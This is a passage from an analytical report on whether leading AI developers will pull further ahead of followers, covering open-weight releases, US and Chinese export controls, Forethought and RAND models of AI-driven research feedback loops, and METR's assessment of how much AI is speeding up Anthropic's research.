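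The 12-day and 23-day waits are a compromise between these interests. Moonshot is the only company offering the model at launch, when interest is highest, and large hosts then have to reach an agreement with it. Moonshot also sells a version that answers two to three times as fast, at twice the price, according to The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Customers who want speed can pay Moonshot for it even though the model is free to download.

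Investors could push Moonshot toward or away from releasing its weights. The Geek, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company completed a funding round in October at a valuation of about $50 billion and hopes to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. Interconnects had expected Chinese open-weight developers to run short of money, perhaps before the end of 2026, but that has not happened to Moonshot. Future shareholders may question why the company gives away its main product, though many of them have heard of it because of its published models.

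Some American companies support open weights because they sell the chips or computing power used to run models. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, and Zhou notes that Nvidia gains when more developers run models on its chips. Microsoft (2026), which rents out computers that run open models, argued in an open letter that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem and not on a single frontier model.

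The leading closed developers have fewer reasons to publish their weights. The Manhattan Institute says they withhold even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. It proposes that Congress give them the antitrust protection they want when they cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. Followers would find it harder to distil closed models but would have a regular supply of American weights. The effect on the gap would depend on how old those weights were.

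The policy paper *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how open to make each model by rigorously assessing its risks, rather than by following ideology or commercial pressure. Under such a system, the most capable models would probably be the last to become open, so followers that depend on open weights would lag most in the riskiest capabilities.

### Limits from Washington

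The accusations over Kimi K3 led to speculation that the United States would add Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List. By mid-October 2026 it had not done so, and Zhou reports no general ban on their models. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences against distillation could make government intervention less urgent.

Congress has considered narrower limits, mainly on the government's own use of Chinese models:

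- The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese developers. It also covers models that someone else has substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

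Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote in October. Both would affect American start-ups more than Moonshot, because a start-up that built its product on Kimi would have to choose between keeping Kimi and keeping its government customers. If many start-ups switched to weaker American weights, some American followers would fall further behind, while Chinese developers would continue as before.

American export controls have not covered published weights so far. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of some advanced models but exempted any that developers had published, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged at the time that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. BIS formally rescinded the whole rule in November 2026, according to WilmerHale.

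Requiring a license to publish weights would also raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes limits because it considers policies that impede domestic open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to America's lead.

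### Limits from Beijing

China came closer to restricting publication. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for "security and controllability". Many observers took his support for open source to settle the matter, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Analysts quoted a month earlier in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) had warned that a regulatory shift might be close.

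On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that officials describe the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

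Accounts of the draft differ on which models it covers. According to The Straits Times, it covers models that are trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety, and that also have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists the data and the technical thresholds as separate triggers, and adds a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. If The Straits Times is right, a developer that avoids such data could publish a model of any size. If Shivam is right, every successor to Kimi K3 would need permission, since K3 already has 2.8 trillion parameters.

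The draft treats open models more leniently than these thresholds suggest. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk points out that it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model.

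Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 19 days after that requirement began, so the requirement did not prevent the year's most important Chinese release. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it could stop open-weight releases but is not doing so now.

If China refused licences, it would mostly harm foreigners. They could still use Chinese models through apps and online services, which the commerce ministry says are outside the controls, but they could not download and adapt the models. Chinese developers could keep sharing weights within China if the government allowed it. Outside China, the measured gap between open and closed models would widen, even though Moonshot and Alibaba would be no further behind OpenAI.

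### Whether open releases are in decline

Alderson makes the case for a decline in open-weight releases. His main example was Meta, which at the time had published none of its Muse models but has since published two. The supply of strong open-weight models grew between July and November 2026, when four developers in three countries released five of the seven models in the table above.

However, a table of published models leaves out those that companies withheld, and some companies have withheld more. Alibaba and Meta reserve certain top models for their own services. The delay before weights are published has also grown, from none for R1 to between 12 and 23 days for the autumn's two flagship releases, though this is a fairly small addition to a lag of three months or more.

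Zhipu's reported delays are not a sign that it is becoming less open, since Tom's Hardware attributes them to a shortage of chips.

The first half of premise 4 is therefore false for 2026 and uncertain for 2027. Moonshot's planned listing or Beijing's final rules could quickly change the supply of open-weight models.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Even if every developer stopped publishing weights, those already released would remain in use. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A law can forbid particular customers to use a model, as section 1651 would, but it cannot remove the copies from computers around the world.

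Further training can also improve those copies. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with additional post-training. Mistral reports that three weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%, although Mistral measured the first score and Artificial Analysis the second. Other companies with enough chips can also train published weights further and use them to teach smaller models. These companies start without Moonshot's or Mistral's training tasks and experience, so their models would probably improve more slowly.

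Followers can keep the capability that old weights give them, but those weights don't improve as the leaders' models do. If K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, it was about four ECI points short of the frontier. If the frontier advances 15 points a year, a follower with no newer weights and no improvements of its own would be about 19 points short a year later. To hold the gap at four points, it would have to produce the 15-point gain itself, and a firm that adapts other developers' models rarely has the compute to do that.

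## Whether AI-driven research lengthens a lead in theory

Premise 5 of the argument for a wider gap is that AI-driven research helps leaders more than it helps followers. Much of the theory behind this premise comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The theory describes what would happen once AI could do all AI research, a stage no developer claims to have reached.

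### A feedback loop in software

"Software" here means everything except chips: training methods, data and the tools around a model. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a toy example in which the number of chips never changes. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

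The general version needs three quantities. A is the level of software, on a scale where doubling A is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R is all the research effort so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles when R doubles (this r has nothing to do with the monthly gain in points used earlier). So

A ∝ R^r, or equivalently R ∝ A^(1/r).

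Once AI does the research, the effort added each month is proportional to A. The percentage growth of R is then proportional to A divided by A^(1/r), and A's percentage growth is r times that. This gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r).

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and better software makes software improve faster. If r is below 1, growth slows as A rises. At exactly 1, growth stays exponential. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so a first doubling of one month leads to these times:

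| Returns r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 30 days | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days | 4.8 days |

With r at 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 82 days. That can't happen, so r would have to fall eventually, perhaps because the software was close to the best the chips could run. With r at 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be roughly as fast as AI improves today with the help of new chips, so even a loop that gradually slows could bring a year of rapid progress.

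### How well anyone knows r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson first raise their best guess to between 1 and 4, because the data leave out gains from post-training and entirely new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because human researchers had more chips every year and the AI researchers in the model do not. They put the chance of a software explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating on fixed hardware, at 30 to 60%.

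Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, give about 50% and cite another estimate that puts r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson worked on all of these estimates, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Every range for the fixed-hardware case includes 1, so the data are consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down.

The historical data used to estimate r may also include gains that came from having more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a handful of innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. If so, r would be lower without more chips. Epoch AI also considers some of the estimates behind earlier analyses too conservative, so not all of its criticism implies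 a lower r.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than models of this kind imply. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Either kind of growth would still widen the capability gap between leaders and followers.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A commenter on the LessWrong version worried that the formal presentation would make crude guesses look like evidence. That objection is fair for the percentages, but the algebra is still useful because it shows what would have to be true for a lead to grow.

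### The same lag with a larger gap

Suppose a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, m months later. The leader's advantage is then whatever it has gained in the last m months. If software improves G-fold a year, the leader's software is better by a factor of

G^(m/12).

With efficiency growing 3-fold a year, a four-month lag is an efficiency gap of 3^(1/3), or 1.44-fold. If AI-driven research tripled the speed of progress, efficiency would grow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold a year, and a four-month lag would be a 3-fold gap.

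| Yearly growth in efficiency | 1-month lag | 4-month lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 27-fold | 1.3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.8 | 10 | 100 |

The gap widens in this way even if the follower makes no mistakes and keeps all its access. In Forethought's 60% case, a follower four months behind would be missing more than a year of progress at recent rates, and in the 20% case, more than three years.

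The gap might not stay that wide. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, the leader's software would be 7.6 times better after four months of automated research, just as the follower began its own. Six months later, the advantage would have shrunk to a factor of 2.4 as both developers slowed down. If r were 3, the leader would accelerate for 82 days and reach whatever limit stopped it before the follower began. The follower would reach the same limit four months after the leader, unless the leader used those four months to prevent it.

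### What would change the lag itself

The lag stays constant only if each developer speeds up when it reaches a certain level of software. If both speed up on the same date, for instance because they rent the same research tools from another company, the lag shrinks. If the tools double both developers' speed, a follower that was four months behind is soon only two months behind, because it now covers in two months what used to take four. The capability gap stays the same.

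For the lag to grow, the follower has to take longer over the same stretch than the leader did. Having less compute would do this. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, spends it on AI researchers in the same way and learns nothing from the leader. At any given level of software, it does 1/k as much research a month, so each step takes k times as long. If the leader needs T months to get from one level to another and the follower starts m months later, its lag at the end is

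m + (k − 1)T.

If a follower starts four months behind with half the leader's compute, its lag grows to 10 months over a stretch that takes the leader six months. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the lag grows to 58 months. In the earlier calculation, a tenfold shortage produced a constant lag of only about 10 months because the follower's effective compute grew as fast as the leader's. Here, a shortage of chips also slows the follower's research.

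The 58 months are an upper estimate, because ten times as many researchers rarely get ten times as much done. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. If ten times as many researchers produced only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as much, the lag would grow to about 17 months. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to hinder each other less than human researchers do, since developers can copy AI researchers and let them share databases.

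A weaker research model has a similar but smaller effect. A follower's model might match the leader's older model on public benchmarks and still be worse at research. If it did 80% as much useful research in the same time, each step would take 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long. Six months of the leader's progress would then take the follower seven and a half months, adding a month and a half to the lag.

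The loss of spillovers matters most for a follower that can't keep up by itself. Let the leader's capability, on a logarithmic scale, rise by g a month. The follower's own research gives it a share p of that rise, and copying closes a share s of the remaining gap each month. The gap stops changing when copying makes up exactly what the follower's own research lacks:

s × gap = (1 − p)g, so gap = (1 − p)g / s and lag = gap / g = (1 − p) / s.

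If a follower's own research runs at 60% of the leader's speed and copying closes 10% of the gap each month, its lag settles at 0.4/0.1 = 4 months. If better secrecy halves the rate of copying, the lag settles at 8 months. If copying stops altogether, the lag grows by 0.4 months every month.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a fuller model with the same two parts, in which the follower's own research speeds up as its capability grows. It distinguishes the lag from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead. In the simple example above, the lag is four months but the catch-up time is about five, because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes.

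### Using the leader's model to overtake it

Parker Whitfill objects that a leader's research may spare its followers from doing the same work. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, uses it to build GPT-7, and uses that to build GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8, and so take the lead while spending far less than OpenAI.

The growth model supports part of this. When the follower rents GPT-8, it gets a better researcher than OpenAI had at the same stage, but it doesn't get OpenAI's accumulated discoveries. Take r = 1, equal compute and a leader whose software has become three times better in four months. The leader did that work with AI researchers that improved along the way, and the follower can use the best ones from the start. It needs

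(1 − 1/3) / ln 3 ≈ 0.61

times as long, or about 2.4 months. This is a real saving, but the leader keeps improving during those 2.4 months. The follower could skip the work entirely only if GPT-8's answers revealed how OpenAI had built it, or if distillation transferred the same abilities.

The usual reply to Whitfill is that OpenAI could keep GPT-8 for its own research and sell a weaker model. Even a two-month delay in release, like some in 2026, would matter more if progress were faster. A two-month-old model is behind by a factor of 1.2 when efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and by a factor of 1.7 when it grows 27-fold.

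Limiting how much each customer can use a model is a less drastic option. Automated research may need a lot of computing power, so a limit could stop a rival from running thousands of AI researchers without most customers noticing. Whitfill doubts that anyone has shown how to enforce a ban on using the model to build competitors.

As with distillation, a follower needs only one leader to sell its best model, and a follower that stole the weights wouldn't need a seller. Whitfill's objection is therefore strongest when several leaders compete to release their models, and weakest when a single leader is so far ahead that it doesn't need to sell its best one.

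### Whether copying gets faster too

In the spillover formula, the effect of faster progress depends on whether s, the rate of copying, also rises. If g, the rate of progress, triples and s stays the same, the lag remains at four months and the capability gap triples. If s triples as well, the lag falls to about six weeks and the capability gap doesn't change. Researchers disagree about which is more likely.

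The argument for a constant s is that ideas have always spread at human speed, through staff who change jobs, spies, and engineers who take months to work out how a rival made its product. If a leader's AI makes progress 100 times as fast as people can, these routes do not speed up to match. Some may close, because a developer that has replaced its researchers with AI has fewer employees who could leak its ideas. A discovery is also likely to be obsolete by the time a follower has reproduced it.

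The opposing argument is that followers will have AI too. Copying a design should be easier than inventing it, because the follower starts with clues. If AI makes invention 100 times as fast, it would probably speed up imitation at least as much. AI might also make theft easier. A follower could use AI agents to try to steal weights, code and training data, and if they succeeded, the lead would shrink no matter how fast the leader was moving.

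The two sides are partly describing different situations, one in which AI researchers compete with human imitators and one in which both leader and follower use AI. The fixed-lag calculation suggests that which one is realistic depends on how fast software improves. If software improves 3-fold a year, a follower four months behind has software only 1.44 times worse than the leader's, so its AI should be almost as good at copying as the leader's is at inventing. If software doubled every nine days, a follower six months behind would have software about a million times worse, and its AI would be a poor match for the leader's. Copying could therefore keep up if the acceleration is mild but fail if it is extreme.

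### Experiments and training time

The basic model treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A simple way to include this is to write monthly research output as

(AI labour)^a × (experiments)^(1 − a),

where a is the share that depends on labour. With a fixed number of chips, and experiments that cost as much as ever, only the first term grows. Progress then accelerates only if a × r is above 1. If labour and experiments matter equally, r has to be above 2, which is the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware.

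They give several reasons why experiments might not hold research back that much. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers could design better tests, find mistakes beforehand and stop a run once the result was clear. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The main counterargument is that useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models. If Epoch AI is right that the benefits of the most valuable innovations appear mainly at large scale, small experiments would fail to reveal them.

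A shortage of experiments slows the leader down, but it doesn't make up for a follower's shortage of chips. A follower with 1/k of the leader's compute can run 1/k as many AI researchers and 1/k as many experiments, so with equally good software it produces 1/k of the leader's research output. Dependence on experiments does reduce the benefit of a better model. Between two developers with equal compute, software three times better gives three times the research output when only labour counts, but √3 ≈ 1.7 times when labour and experiments count equally. The more research depends on experiments, the more a lead depends on chips, and some followers have less than a tenth of the leaders' compute.

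Training time also limits the loop. A discovery makes the AI researchers better only after the developer has trained a model that uses it. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, any number fits into eight months. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they concede that training might not get shorter.

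Forethought's 2026 analysis describes the time for one trip round the loop as a neglected factor. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes this delay, and allows for the possibility that the rest of the development process reduces AI's contribution below its potential. If one trip takes three months, a follower four months behind is between one and two trips behind. Its disadvantage would become enormous only if each trip brought a very large improvement or the trips became much shorter.

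### RAND's model of a lasting lead

An early lead could also last for economic reasons. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies whose AI can completely replace human workers. It tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is (x), how widely they use it (z) and how much hardware they have to run it (h). All the gaps are logarithms, so equal steps represent equal ratios. Investment in other capital adds to the effect.

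After the leader's initial head start has worn off, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change as follows:

change in x = −d_x · x + β · z

change in z = −d_z · z + ρ · x

Here d_x and d_z are the rates at which the gaps fade as the follower imitates and catches up. β measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI increases use. The gaps close if d_x + d_z is above zero and

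d_x · d_z > β · ρ.

This means imitation has to be stronger than the loop in which use improves AI and better AI attracts more use. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps fade at 20% a year and both β and ρ are 0.9. The left side of the condition is then 0.04 and the right side is 0.81, so the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks.

When hardware is scarce, it limits how much AI each economy can use. The leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on more hardware. If μ is the strength of this reinvestment and d_h the rate at which the hardware gap fades, the leader's advantage grows when

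β · μ > d_x · (d_h − μ).

A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader, if the leader can afford to relieve its own shortage faster than the follower can. A leader can also pull away if d_x is sufficiently negative, meaning that a technology gap causes itself to widen, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the gap closed. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times richer within 20 years. In the rest, the gap grew more slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to do so, and 96% of them included self-reinforcing technology.

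These proportions depend heavily on the parameter ranges. Sytsma let d_x vary evenly from 0.30 to −0.50, so technology was self-reinforcing by assumption in five-eighths of the runs. The −0.50 comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates of faster research, combined with the assumptions that only the leader automates its research and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation. Whether followers could copy fast enough is therefore built into the assumptions. Even the fastest imitation in the simulations takes 2.3 years to halve a technology gap, which looks slow for a field in which several developers reproduced reasoning models within months.

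Sytsma also assumes that AI always does what its operators intend, that the economies don't trade goods or services, and that the strength of each effect never changes. These assumptions leave out forces that could help or hurt the leader. Sytsma presents the results as conditions for a lasting lead, not as a forecast. They also concern national income over decades, so they are of little use in predicting whether a four-month lag will grow to six.

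The model adds a second way for a lead to last, which requires no explosion in research and is easier to interrupt than the first. Sytsma tested restrictions on the leader's research and hardware that began once it was five times richer. At medium strength, they prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of the cases with it.

### When progress needs factories

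How far a leader could get by itself depends on whether better software is enough. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops that AI could drive. The loops would probably start in the order shown and add to one another. The researchers' estimates of the probability of acceleration are rough and assume that neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

| What AI improves | Main delays | Chance that progress accelerates | Countries most likely to be involved |
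|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | About 50% | United States |
| Software and chip technology | Months to change factories and make the new chips | About 75% | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | Also China, the Gulf states and many others |

A software-only loop would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best methods. Davidson and colleagues think it could concentrate power in one country or even one company. The loop needs no new factories or foreign suppliers, so a follower would have little chance to obstruct it and little time to respond.

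If progress also needs better chips, the leader has to work with companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines for printing them. These suppliers could demand a large share of the profits or sell to a rival leader. Export controls would limit how much Chinese followers gain from this.

A loop that includes mining, construction and robots would suit China better, because of its industrial base and its ability to expand quickly. It would also take years to accelerate. Under the fixed-lag formula, a lag of a few months does not become a large gap when growth is slow, though a country that builds factories faster could still move ahead.

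Davidson and colleagues also think a mixed case is plausible, in which software improves about 1,000-fold in a burst and then stalls until better chips arrive. A follower some months behind would be at its greatest disadvantage during the burst. It could catch up in software during the stall if it had enough chips to finish the same research and the leader had not used its head start to secure the next generation of chip factories.

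## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

AI can do most of a developer's work without making the developer's models improve much faster. The share of work AI does, how much it speeds up individual tasks and how much it speeds up overall progress are different measures. Only faster overall progress drives the feedback loop. Faster progress extends a leader's lead only if followers gain less from AI than the leader does.

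Suppose AI does a share f of a project s times as fast as people did and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If AI makes half the work 50 times faster and people need as long as before for the other half, the whole job gets about 1.96 times faster, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.01) ≈ 1.96. This is Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an example at the company, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing much more code.

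### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures are self-reported by Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic executives have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader measure, the share of all its AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic uses Slack messages and other work records to rate each kind of work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI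 surging*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Benjamin Todd extrapolates from these figures that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. AI is probably taking over the easiest work to hand over first, so automating the rest may go more slowly.

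Both shares can also rise without speeding up research, because AI does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents it as work that would not have happened without Claude, so it did not put the company four years ahead of schedule.

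The amount of code has a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa has tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for researchers, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. If researchers once spent half their time coding and always needed code and other work in the same proportion, they could at most double their output of code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase would therefore mean that they now use more code for each piece of research, and some of that code may be worth little.

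### How much faster single tasks go

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

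The factor of 52 measures how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude works. It also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more useful because it shows that, on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score, Claude went from roughly a skilled person's level to far above it in 11 months.

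Anthropic has also tested Claude on a more open-ended problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

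Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude can correct many mistakes, but a company that always followed its advice would also override many good decisions.

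In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. By October, staff using the best internal model reported producing around 12 times as much, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

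These answers are poor evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, it criticised the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own research showing that people judge such effects badly. The October answers came from quick polls on Slack. Even if they were accurate, they would describe individuals' work, while a company's research also depends on chips for experiments. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, as in the earlier example, four times the labour gives only twice the research, and 12 times the labour gives about 3.5 times.

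### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and about 15 interviews with staff.

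METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered the interviews and other data, and judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

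METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress to AI itself, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

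Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

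The difference between a factor of 1.8 and one of 2.1 matters little to a rival but more to Anthropic, whose safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR believes Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

| Estimate | Date | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report (Brinsa) | August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Private version of the same report (Brinsa) | August 2026 | Just under 2, possibly more |
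| Claude Opus 5.5 system card (Mowshowitz) | September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card (Infobae) | Autumn 2026 | 1.7 |
| METR, from benchmark scores (Infobae) | November 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement (Infobae) | November 2026 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The August figures estimate the effect of AI, whereas METR's cover faster progress from any cause. METR's benchmark figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

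The finding depends on those unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026 rule that out, but nobody outside can test them.

Readers cannot check the rest of METR's case either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR takes donations but no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to go public when the report came out, and faster progress could attract investors, but its lower August estimate suggests it was not trying to make the acceleration look as large as possible.

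The comparison could still exaggerate the change. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

### What public benchmarks show

Outsiders can check separately for acceleration by looking at released models, and so far they have seen nothing comparable. The best public score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Based on the May 2026 scores, the leaders gained 11 points in the seven months between o1-preview and o3, when the first reasoning models came out. Scores then rose more slowly, by 12 points in the year between o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro, when Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding.

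Task lengths follow a similar pattern. Anthropic writes that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. It puts that length at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The length therefore doubled more than four times in the first year and three times in the second, so most of the speed-up came before AI agents wrote much of Anthropic's code. However, these figures stop in early 2026, and METR had too few longer tasks to establish more than that Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours.

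An index like Epoch AI's could easily miss a recent acceleration. A discovery made in July affects the public frontier only after the developer has trained and released a model that uses it. And because the frontier is the best score from any company, a company that starts behind can double its pace for months before the top score moves.

The index also doesn't measure how much research each point required. If points are getting harder to earn, progress may have slowed without AI, so AI could be speeding up research even though the index still rises by a steady 15 points a year.

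### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A developer can make progress twice as fast with AI's help and still depend on ever more people and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster with the number of people and chips held fixed.

Their basic model has two loops. More efficient algorithms affect how easily researchers find the next improvement, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps to find it. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Let a be the direct effect of existing efficiency on the rate of improvement, b the effect of more capable AI on that rate, and c the effect of efficiency on AI capability. Progress accelerates by itself if

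a + b × c > 1.

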